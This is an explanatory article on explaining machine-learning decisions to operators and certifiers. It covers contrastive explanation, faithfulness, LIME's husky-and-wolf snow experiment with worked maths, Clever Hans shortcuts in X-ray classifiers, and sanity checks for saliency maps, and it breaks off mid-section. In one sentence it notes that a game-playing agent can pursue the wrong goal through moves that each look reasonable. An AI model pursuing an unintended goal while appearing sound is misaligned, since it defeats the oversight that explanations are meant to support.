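# Explaining machine-learning decisions to operators and certifiers: the husky-and-wolf classifier and the harder case of systems that act

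## What it means to explain a neural network's output to a person

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and puts out other numbers, such as a probability for each possible label or a score for each possible action. An explanation is information about why the network produced an output, in terms that the people who supervise or approve the system can use. The research field that tries to supply such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

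The arithmetic inside a network is simple. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.2 and a constant of 0.1, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1, so the unit outputs 0.5. Many units side by side make a layer, and each layer feeds the next. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many examples to reduce the error, so nobody picks an individual weight or decides what a given unit is for.

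In one sense, the input, the weights and the calculations are a full account of any output, but that account is of no use to a user, partly because it contains too many numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels square is 150,528 numbers, and a first layer of a thousand units, each with a weight for every one of those numbers, has about 150 million weights. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that the features a model has learned may also differ from the ones a person would use, so the model would be hard to interpret even if someone could inspect it. Noise too faint for a person to see can change an image model's label, because it affects features that no person relies on.

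### Classifiers and policies

A classifier is a model, y = f(x), that maps an input x, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of labels y, such as "husky" or "wolf". A policy is a rule, a = π(s), by which a system chooses an action a in each situation, or state, s. The same kind of network can serve as either, but a policy's action affects which state comes next, while a classifier's label has no effect on which photograph comes next. *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes the standard set-up, in which each action moves the system to a new state, with some probability for each possible successor, and the system then chooses again. Such a system is called a sequential decision-making system, and the merit of each choice depends on what follows from it.

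Take a patient on a ventilator in intensive care. A classifier could read the patient's measurements and put out "ready to breathe unaided" or "not ready". A policy could decide every hour whether to disconnect the machine or wait. Engineers often obtain policies by reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The quantities involved are these (the figures are invented):

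- **Reward**, r, is a number that scores each step. Example: −1 for every further hour on the machine, +10 when the patient breathes unaided, −10 if staff have to reconnect the patient.
- **Return**, G, is the discounted sum of future rewards: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Example: with γ = 0.9, two more hours of waiting and then a success give −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.
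- **Action value**, Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Example: if disconnecting now works half the time, Q(s, disconnect) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also defines V(s), the expected return from a state when the policy chooses the first action too. Estimates of either kind are called value functions. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that, given accurate action values for the best possible policy, one need only take the action with the highest Q in each state. If two hours of waiting make success certain, Q(s, wait) is 6.2 and Q(s, disconnect) is 0, so the policy waits, even though waiting loses a point this hour and disconnecting might earn ten.

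The patient's present measurements only partly explain why the system is waiting. The decision also depends on what could happen in the coming hours, what the policy will do during them, and the rewards a designer chose. The values 6.2 and 0 give the ranking but don't show which future events produced it.

### What people want when they ask why

Computer scientists long relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, instead surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. His most important finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer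 when the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

Miller's running example is an imaginary classifier of spiders, insects and similar animals. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, the answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six; the explanation need not mention eyes or wings. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a fly rather than a beetle, the answer must cite something other than legs, such as five eyes against two, because both animals have six legs. An explanation therefore has to fit the question as well as the model, and a display that shows everyone the same thing will often fail to answer what a particular person asked. *Explainable AI* (2017) makes the point, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Lipton, that such contrastive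 questions are easier to answer because one needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause. But when nobody states the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind, the system or its designer has to guess it.

Some researchers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Miller reports that, for Van Bouwel and Weber, some why-questions simply request a causal story, usually out of curiosity, while people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. One contrast they list is over time, as when someone asks why an object has property P now when it had property Q earlier. This is a natural question to ask about a policy, for example why it disconnected at four o'clock and not at three.

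People also select only a few causes to explain an event, and they favour abnormal ones. Miller cites a short story, used in psychology experiments, about a fatal car accident. Its causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people pick out one or two. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, they prefer "faulty seals" to "there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although the oxygen was certain and the seals only likely. Miller therefore does not call a printed chain of causes an explanation, even if it is correct, because the reader still has to select the causes that matter and may be unable to.

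Explanation is also social. A good explainer works from what the listener already knows, and listeners interpret what they hear through their existing beliefs. They accept an explanation more readily if it fits those beliefs and cites few causes. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people preferred to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease rather than several, and switched only when the statistics favoured several by a wide margin. These qualities help a false explanation convince people as much as they help a true one. Miller notes that if the goal is trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might serve better. Safety engineers should fear explanations chosen this way. Most of his evidence also concerns people explaining everyday events to other people. Miller argues that people want the same from machines, which is plausible, but his review does not test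 it.

### Faithful and merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that the field had been conflating: faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A judge who sees a prediction that an offender will reoffend, along with a plausible reason that played no part in the computation, may be worse off than a judge who sees no reason.

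An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but none of the highlights shows how the model reached its answer. Neither users' opinions nor their success can therefore measure faithfulness. Testing it requires intervening on the model, for instance by erasing the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes.

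*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output. Of five methods, tested on text and tabular data, only two clearly helped, each in one kind of test. Users' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore counts utility as a third quality of explanations, alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

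No explanation shorter than the model can be perfectly faithful to it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. She concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, one can trust neither the explanations nor the model. Jacovi and Goldberg start from the same premise but propose judging faithfulness by degree, so that a method can be faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. Rudin's conclusion seems right for a user who cannot tell which explanations are wrong. Separate testing to find where the explanations hold would put that user in a better position.

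An explanation can also be accurate and still leave out what matters. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For images, researchers draw these scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which region mattered but not how the network used it, so they don't explain why it would label the dog a husky rather than a flute.

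### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation covers a single output, while a global explanation covers the whole model. McDermid and colleagues report that local explanations are far more common for complex models. A local explanation describes how the model handled one input, so it may not hold for others.

Most explanations are post hoc, produced by applying a second method to a trained network. The alternative is a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of if-then rules. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for readable models and that the supposed loss of accuracy is often a myth. On a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought much larger gains. A three-rule model using age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary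 tool for predicting reoffending that needs more than 130 inputs.

Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities. She grants that deep networks have a major advantage on images, though she thinks designers can make those networks somewhat readable too. McDermid and colleagues see real trade-offs, because simple models are less powerful and might not be adequate for the task. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking. Researchers had made that claim about attention, a mechanism in language models that weights some words above others, until later work cast doubt on it.

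Even a readable model may be only one part of a machine. Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* describes an invented accident in which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Asked why it did not stop, the system answers that a car was close behind and that no other manoeuvre was possible. The investigator finds only after further questions that the image-processing module had failed to classify the pedestrian, who was half hidden by packages, as human. The first answer was correct for the component that chose the manoeuvre, but it did not reveal the fault in the module that supplied that component's information.

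### Three people with different questions

In *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems, Ward advises deciding who needs to understand the system, what they need to understand and when, before choosing a method. McDermid and colleagues illustrate why with two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Both learned from the records of 1,839 admissions, and on 231 others they scored 86.5% and 87.1%. DeepLIFT, an attribution method, then showed that they weighted the inputs quite differently. The first gave almost no importance to ethnicity, gender and age, and more to things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The second gave noticeable importance to age and gender.

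The clinician at the bedside is the operator, the person who supervises or uses a system while it runs and can accept, change or reject what it proposes. She has to decide whether to accept a proposal now, so she needs a local explanation that she can compare with information she has and the model lacks. The explanation should help her rely on the system appropriately, which means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It must also arrive before she has to decide. DeepLIFT took one or two minutes on a modest computer to produce the charts in this case, which is acceptable for a decision about the next hour but too slow for one that has to be made within seconds.

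A certifier is the person or authority that decides, before use and after changes, whether the evidence for a system is sufficient for its intended use. Here the certifier is a healthcare regulator with no particular patient in mind, who wants to know which of two equally accurate networks to approve, for which patients, and whether the training records resemble those patients. The charts help the regulator identify good questions about age and gender but don't answer them, and McDermid and colleagues warn that a model that does not formally use such characteristics can still be biased.

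A developer wants to know what to fix. A high score in an odd place may point to a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world. In a 2016 experiment, for example, an image classifier used snow to tell wolves from huskies. A rough explanation can still be useful to a developer if it leads to a fault that further tests confirm. The University of York's *Explainability* guidance separates this use from the certifier's, listing explanations that justify a decision separately from those used to correct errors, improve performance and discover what shapes the learning. European aviation guidance also separates audiences, but uses its own categories.

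The ventilator case is an illustration and includes no trial of whether clinicians made better decisions with the charts. McDermid and colleagues count it in the first network's favour that its scores agree with clinical knowledge. That is a sensible reason to examine the second network more closely, but on its own it is only a judgement of plausibility.

### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. In safety-critical industries, developers set out the argument and evidence in a structured safety case, which breaks a top claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the ventilator predictor, the top claim might be that the tool is acceptably safe for giving clinicians hourly advice on one hospital's adult wards. The smaller claims would be that the training records represent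 the patients on those wards, that the error rate is tolerable for each group of patients, that clinicians catch enough of the errors, and that someone will notice if performance drifts.

An attribution chart could support one or two of these, such as a claim that the predictions depend on clinical signs. It does not show how often the tool is wrong or justify the choices behind it. McDermid and colleagues stress that XAI methods describe what a model does, and that the people who chose the data and accepted the trade-offs must justify those choices themselves.

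They nevertheless expect explanations to become more important in assurance, because testing and verification of machine learning seem unlikely to become as rigorous as they are for conventional software. But if a safety case relies on an explanation such as the chart, it also needs evidence that the explanation is faithful, which the certifier must check too.

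## The husky-and-wolf experiment

An explanation is easiest to judge when someone already knows what is wrong with the model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained an image classifier to rely on snow. They showed people its answers, then the parts of each picture that had produced them. The explanations came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method the same paper introduced. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers citing the 2016 paper by January 2025.

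### A classifier built to fail

Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They used an early layer of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained on other pictures, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers. They then trained a logistic regression model on these lists to tell the two animals apart. This simple model weights the numbers, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability.

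The classifier labelled 60 further photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers had deliberately given it a flaw of the kind that careless data collection produces by accident, to see whether people would detect it.

Retellings often leave out that the flaw was deliberate. *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020) describes a network that did extremely well on its training data and poorly in practice. A University of California, Irvine, news item on a talk by Singh describes a classifier that a student built in a few hours and that seemed to work at first. Both versions make it sound as if LIME had uncovered an unexpected fault. The experiment is evidence only that people can recognise a planted fault when an explanation points to it.

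### Why accuracy hides the flaw

Participants saw the classifier's answers for ten new photographs, five of wolves and five of huskies. Eight answers were correct. The classifier mislabeled a wolf on snowless ground as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf.

A pure snow detector, which calls every animal in snow a wolf and every other animal a husky, would get the same eight right. If half of the photographs show wolves, its accuracy is

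accuracy = ½ · p + ½ · (1 − q),

where p is the share of wolves that stand in snow and q is the share of huskies that do. On the training photographs p is 1 and q is 0, so the detector scores 100%. On the ten test photographs p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, which gives 80%. Where snow is unrelated to the animal, p equals q and the accuracy is 50%, however much snow there is. For a collection of sled dogs in winter and wolves in summer, with p at 0.2 and q at 0.8, it would be 20%. The detector is the same in all four cases. Developers usually measure accuracy on examples held back from the collection they trained on, and those examples share whatever bias the collection has.

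In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues describe an unplanned flaw in a classifier trained to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 newsgroups, a standard collection of old internet discussions. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-back posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, which the researchers had gathered separately. LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism group. When the researchers removed many such words and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-back posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by held-back accuracy would have favored the version that did worse on the web pages.

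### What 27 people concluded

Ribeiro and colleagues chose 27 graduate students and professors in machine learning and fields that apply it, because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations. After seeing the ten predictions without explanations, the participants said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the explanations. Three evaluators independently read the answers, and a majority vote decided whether each person had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

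Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Those who had mentioned snow beforehand had also speculated about other patterns, and the explanations made participants much more certain that snow was the deciding factor.

Twelve people guessed that the classifier relied on snow before they saw the explanations. They were experts looking at ten pictures, and the two errors were strong clues, since the classifier got wrong the only wolf without snow and the only husky with it. The explanations helped 13 more people reach the answer. A group without this training might have gained more from the explanations because fewer would have guessed the answer beforehand, or less because fewer would have known why relying on snow is a problem.

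The sample is small. The paper gives only totals, not each person's pair of answers, but the totals are enough to set limits on how likely chance is to produce such shifts. If the explanations had no effect, anyone who changed their mind would be as likely to move one way as the other. A shift as lopsided as the one from 12 to 25 would then occur in at most about 1 in 400 such experiments. For the fall in trust from 10 to 3, the figure is between 1 in 64 and 1 in 11, depending on how many people moved in each direction. The evidence that people noticed the snow is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they lost trust.

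The experiment also had no control group of people who answered twice without seeing explanations in between. Some people may have changed their answers because they looked at the pictures a second time or sensed that the researchers expected a change. These effects seem unlikely to account for most of the 13 new mentions of snow, because the explanations showed people the snow directly. They are a more serious concern for the question about trust.

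The participants also did not see a sound classifier for comparison, so someone who became suspicious of any model after seeing any explanation would have counted as a success. The experiment can therefore show people losing trust in a flawed model, but it cannot show appropriate reliance, which also requires them to keep trusting a sound one.

Another experiment in the paper partly fills this gap. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers who were not machine-learning experts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw explanations from the two newsgroup classifiers side by side and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each combination of methods for producing explanations and choosing examples was tested on 100 workers. They did well in every setting, and best when they saw LIME explanations for posts that an algorithm had picked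 to cover the important words without repetition. Again, no group had to choose without explanations. UCI reports that in a test included in Singh's talk, people correctly predicted what a model would do about 60% of the time without explanations and over 90% of the time with them.

### How LIME produces an explanation

LIME changes the picture, records how the network's output changes, and summarises the results in a simpler model. It does not examine the network's weights. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the software's default settings, which differ slightly from those in the original paper. The procedure has five steps.

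1. Divide the picture into regions. An algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels, typically about 100 of them.
2. Hide some regions at random. By default each region has an even chance of staying visible, and the software makes 1,000 altered pictures in this way. It fills a hidden region with that region's average colour, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues describe turning it grey.
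3. Run the model on every altered picture and record the probability it gives to the label in question, such as "wolf".
4. Give each altered picture a weight according to how close it is to the original, so that pictures with little hidden count for more.
5. Fit a sparse linear model to the results, which means a model that adds up one coefficient for each visible region and uses only a few regions. The display then shows the regions with the largest positive coefficients.

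Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal of the procedure as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ],

where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The word "argmin" means the choice of g that makes the bracket as small as possible. The symbols are:

- **x** is the original picture, and x′ describes it as a row of ones, one for each region.
- **z′** is a mask, a row of ones and zeros in which 1 means that a region is visible and 0 that it is hidden. The altered picture itself is z. The sum Σ runs over all the altered pictures.
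- **f(z)** is the probability that the model gives to the label for picture z.
- **g** is a candidate explanation, and G is the set of all candidates, here the linear models. For a given mask, g(z′) = w · z′ adds up the coefficients w of the visible regions. In practice there is also a constant.
- **πₓ(z)** is the weight for closeness, exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered picture and the original. It is 1 for the original and shrinks as D grows, and σ sets how fast. It has nothing to do with a policy, for which π is also the usual symbol.
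- **L** is the total weighted squared error. A low value means that g closely matches the model for pictures similar to x.
- **Ω(g)** is a penalty for complexity. It is zero if g uses at most K regions and infinite if it uses more, where K is a limit that the user sets.
- **ξ(x)** is the resulting explanation.

Comparing every possible set of K regions would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select K regions with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. They then fit the weights of those regions by least squares. Running the model takes most of the computing time. In 2016, explaining a single prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes.

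### A worked example with three regions

Take a photograph of a husky in snow, and suppose that it has only three regions: snow, head and body. Suppose also that the classifier's score for "wolf" follows the formula

score = 0.10 + 0.70·snow + 0.10·head + 0.08·snow·head,

where each word stands for 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The numbers are invented. The body has no effect, and the last term means that the head counts for more when there is snow. LIME has no access to the formula, only to the scores. Three regions allow just eight masks, so one can try them all.

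| Snow | Head | Body | Score | Weight for closeness | Linear fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | +0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.96 | +0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.08 | +0.02 |
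| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.08 | +0.02 |

The linear fit in the table ignores the weights and treats all eight rows alike. Because every combination appears exactly once, the least-squares coefficient of a region is simply the average score when it is visible minus the average score when it is hidden. For snow this is 0.89 − 0.15 = 0.74, for the head 0.59 − 0.45 = 0.14, and for the body zero. The constant is the overall average, 0.52, minus half of each coefficient, which leaves 0.08. The explanation is therefore

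fit = 0.08 + 0.74·snow + 0.14·head.

A formula that Garreau and Mardaoui derive gives the same answer. With very many equally weighted samples, a region's coefficient is twice the gap between the average score when that region is visible and the overall average. For snow, that is 2 × (0.89 − 0.52) = 0.74.

The weights in the table come from the software's default setting. With them, the fit becomes roughly 0.05 + 0.76·snow + 0.16·head. These coefficients are closer to the effects of hiding a single region of the actual photograph, where the score drops by 0.78 without the snow and by 0.18 without the head. If the user allows only one region (K = 1), the display shows only a patch of snow.

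The linear fit leaves out the interaction between snow and head. In the formula, showing the head adds 0.10 without snow and 0.18 with it, but in the unweighted fit it adds 0.14 either way. The omission is harmless here because no row is off by more than 0.02. But if the classifier gave "wolf" a score of 1 when both snow and head were visible and 0 otherwise, the unweighted fit would be −0.25 + 0.5·snow + 0.5·head, which gives the full photograph 0.75 instead of 1. A person would see two equally important regions and could not tell whether each raises the score by itself or only when both are visible. Garreau and Mardaoui show that the problem grows with the number of regions. If a detector responds only when all p regions are visible, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), so five required regions would get about 0.06 each.

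Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, found such a gap with a real network. Inception v3 gave a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog, and LIME gave two adjacent regions coefficients of about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first region visible, the probability was 77%. Revealing the second as well raised it by only 4 percentage points, to 81%, far less than that region's coefficient suggests.

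Ribeiro and colleagues propose measuring how well the fit matches the samples and reporting the result to the user. In the eight-row example, the fit accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the scores, but for the classifier that needs both regions it would account for only 67%. A low figure would be a useful warning, but a high one means only that the fit matches the model on pictures with patches missing, which can be very unlike photographs. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) examined 100,000 of LIME's altered pictures and found that the network's top labels were heavily skewed towards a few classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze".

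### Was it really the snow?

The best evidence that the classifier relied on snow comes from its training and test results, rather than from LIME. The researchers chose the training pictures to produce that flaw, and the classifier's answers on the 60 further photographs matched the presence or absence of snow. LIME's explanations agreed with what was already known. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on text classifiers simple enough to read directly, each using at most ten words for any one review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words those classifiers used.

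One can also test an explanation by changing the input and checking whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* describes a newsgroup classifier that assigned a message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME's coefficients for the words "Host" and "NNTP", both from the message header, were 0.14 and 0.12. Removing the two words brought the probability close to 0.31, which is the original probability minus the two coefficients.

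Sokol and Flach nevertheless doubt the conclusion about snow. If LIME fills a hidden region with its average colour, a hidden patch of snow becomes an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so hiding it hardly changes the model's output. In the worked example, if the model still treated hidden snow as snow, the coefficient for snow would fall from 0.74 to zero. This is a good objection to the software's default setting but a weaker one to the 2016 result. The fault they describe would make snow look less important than it is, and the 2016 paper reports grey patches, which do remove the white. Sokol and Flach also ran their tests on the full Inception v3 network, not the deliberately bad classifier.

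Van Busschbach (2023) independently reconstructed the experiment for a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, and the results support the original finding with some qualifications. Van Busschbach trained a logistic regression directly on the pixels of ten pictures of wolves in snow and ten of huskies without it. The classifier got seven of ten test pictures right. LIME marked mostly snow in a picture of a wolf and in one of a husky in a snowy landscape that the classifier had called a wolf. It also marked the wolf's brown leg, possibly because all the wolves in the data were brown and most of the pictures had part of the wolf in about that spot. Running LIME again with different random choices changed some of the marked regions, as did hiding regions with black instead of grey. The snow was still easy to spot each time, but van Busschbach doubts that a subtler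 bias would have been.

"Snow" is also a person's summary of what the highlighted patches have in common. The original classifier responded to light backgrounds at the bottom of the picture as well, so it may have relied more on brightness and position than on anything specific to snow. Hiding whole patches cannot separate these possibilities. That would require testing the classifier on pictures with pale sand, or with snow at the top of the frame.

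### Five conditions that made the case easy

The experiment worked partly because the researchers chose a case that met five helpful conditions. Many of the systems that operators and certifiers deal with meet only some of these conditions, or none.

1. The classifier had one fixed input. Apart from its own weights, everything that affected the answer was in a single photograph. LIME could alter that photograph as often as necessary, and people could study the result without hurry. The policy for the ventilator patient, by contrast, meets new measurements every hour.

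2. People could name the regions. The classifier worked with the outputs of an early network layer, which mean nothing to a person, but a patch of the photograph is recognisably snow, fur or an ear. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction by the same three researchers, shows how much the viewer contributes. The Inception network gave a picture of a tree frog some probability of being a pool table, and LIME highlighted parts of the frog. It was the researchers who observed that its hands and eyes look like billiard balls on a green background. Some properties do not belong to any region at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no selection of patches could explain.

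3. The right answer was known. Anyone familiar with dogs could see that the animal was a husky, and everyone could agree that snow is not part of what makes an animal a wolf. The first of these facts exposes the error and the second exposes the bad reason for it. With the ventilator, a clinician who keeps a patient on the machine for another hour never finds out what would have happened if she had disconnected it.

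4. There was one output, and nothing followed from it, so the probability of "wolf" was all that needed explaining. One could apply LIME to a policy, hide some of its inputs and see which of them affect its present choice. That would not show what the choice leads to, and a game-playing agent, for instance, can pursue the wrong goal through moves that each look reasonable.

5. The flaw was visible in the picture. Snow was there to highlight, and it looked out of place as a reason. Image explanations have done worse in later tests where the flaw was less obvious, and even the snow flaw does not show up in every picture. When van Busschbach asked LIME to explain why a husky without snow was a husky, every region received a coefficient of zero. The classifier was answering "husky" because snow was missing, and hiding parts of a picture with grey can remove snow but never add it. Every altered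 picture therefore came out as "husky", which left the linear model with no differences to explain. The other husky pictures that van Busschbach tried gave similar results, so someone who had looked only at those would have seen no sign of the flaw.

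## When nobody knows what the flaw is: later tests of image explanations

In the husky experiment, the researchers chose the flaw, and anyone could recognise it in the pictures. A certifier given a new classifier does not know whether it has a flaw or what one would look like. Since 2016, researchers have used explanations to find flaws that nobody had planted. Controlled tests have been less encouraging, mostly because explanations are of little use to people who do not already suspect the flaw.

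### Flaws that nobody planted

Researchers call a model that gets right answers from the wrong cue a "Clever Hans" model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse called Hans, who seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces. He could not answer when he couldn't see them.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a flaw in a classifier that recognised horses. The researchers compared an older kind of image model, a Fisher vector classifier, with a deep neural network. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 pictures, and both scored very well on test pictures. The researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output backwards, dividing it at each step among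 the units that contributed. Each input ends up with a share R, and the shares add up to the output: R₁ + R₂ + … = f(x).

The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, but nobody had noticed because people rarely look through a whole collection. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older model's answer and barely changed the network's. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer switched from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the map that the older model relied on the tag, but nobody would have known to try them without the map.

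Reading maps one at a time takes too long for a large collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically by similarity, a procedure called SpRAy. For the older model's horse pictures, it produced four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. It also exposed a flaw in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software fills in the borders, and around aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use these blue borders to recognise aeroplanes, and changing how the borders were filled strongly affected its predictions. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. Clustering left them with less to inspect, but a person still had to judge that a blue border is not a valid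 reason to classify a picture as an aeroplane.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the methods of recent publications. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any difference between the two sources, instead of signs of the disease, to tell positive X-rays from negative ones. On X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

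Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the edges of the image, arrows, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the letters by swapping them between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of the source of the positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, an effect significantly larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image, where a difference in patient position would put it, also raised the odds.

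The researchers already had reason to suspect shortcuts because of how the data had been assembled and because the networks performed worse on outside data. The maps helped them identify which shortcuts the networks used. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data can miss a shortcut that is also present there. For example, patient position differed between positive and negative X-rays in both the American and the Spanish data. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their results support looking beyond accuracy, but successes like these cannot show how often explanations miss a flaw, because flaws that nobody finds go unreported.

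### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A saliency map can look sensible even if it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a new network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of the labels. This network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

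The plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which computes a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without a trained model or training data.

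Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are. The map therefore always traces the digit. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the label, but a person looking at the shape could easily miss that.

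Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer image model and found that the maps changed greatly when the weights were random. Passing the test rules out only the worst failure, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

### Visible and invisible flaws

The most direct test of the husky result came from a group with the same lead researcher. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted flaws in classifiers and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or named dog breeds. To plant a flaw, the researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to every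 training picture of a single class. They describe the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible.

To check that a classifier had learned the flaw, they added the signal to pictures that it did not assign to the chosen class. They counted the classifier as flawed if more than 85% of these pictures then switched to that class, and as sound if, for every signal and class, fewer than 10% switched.

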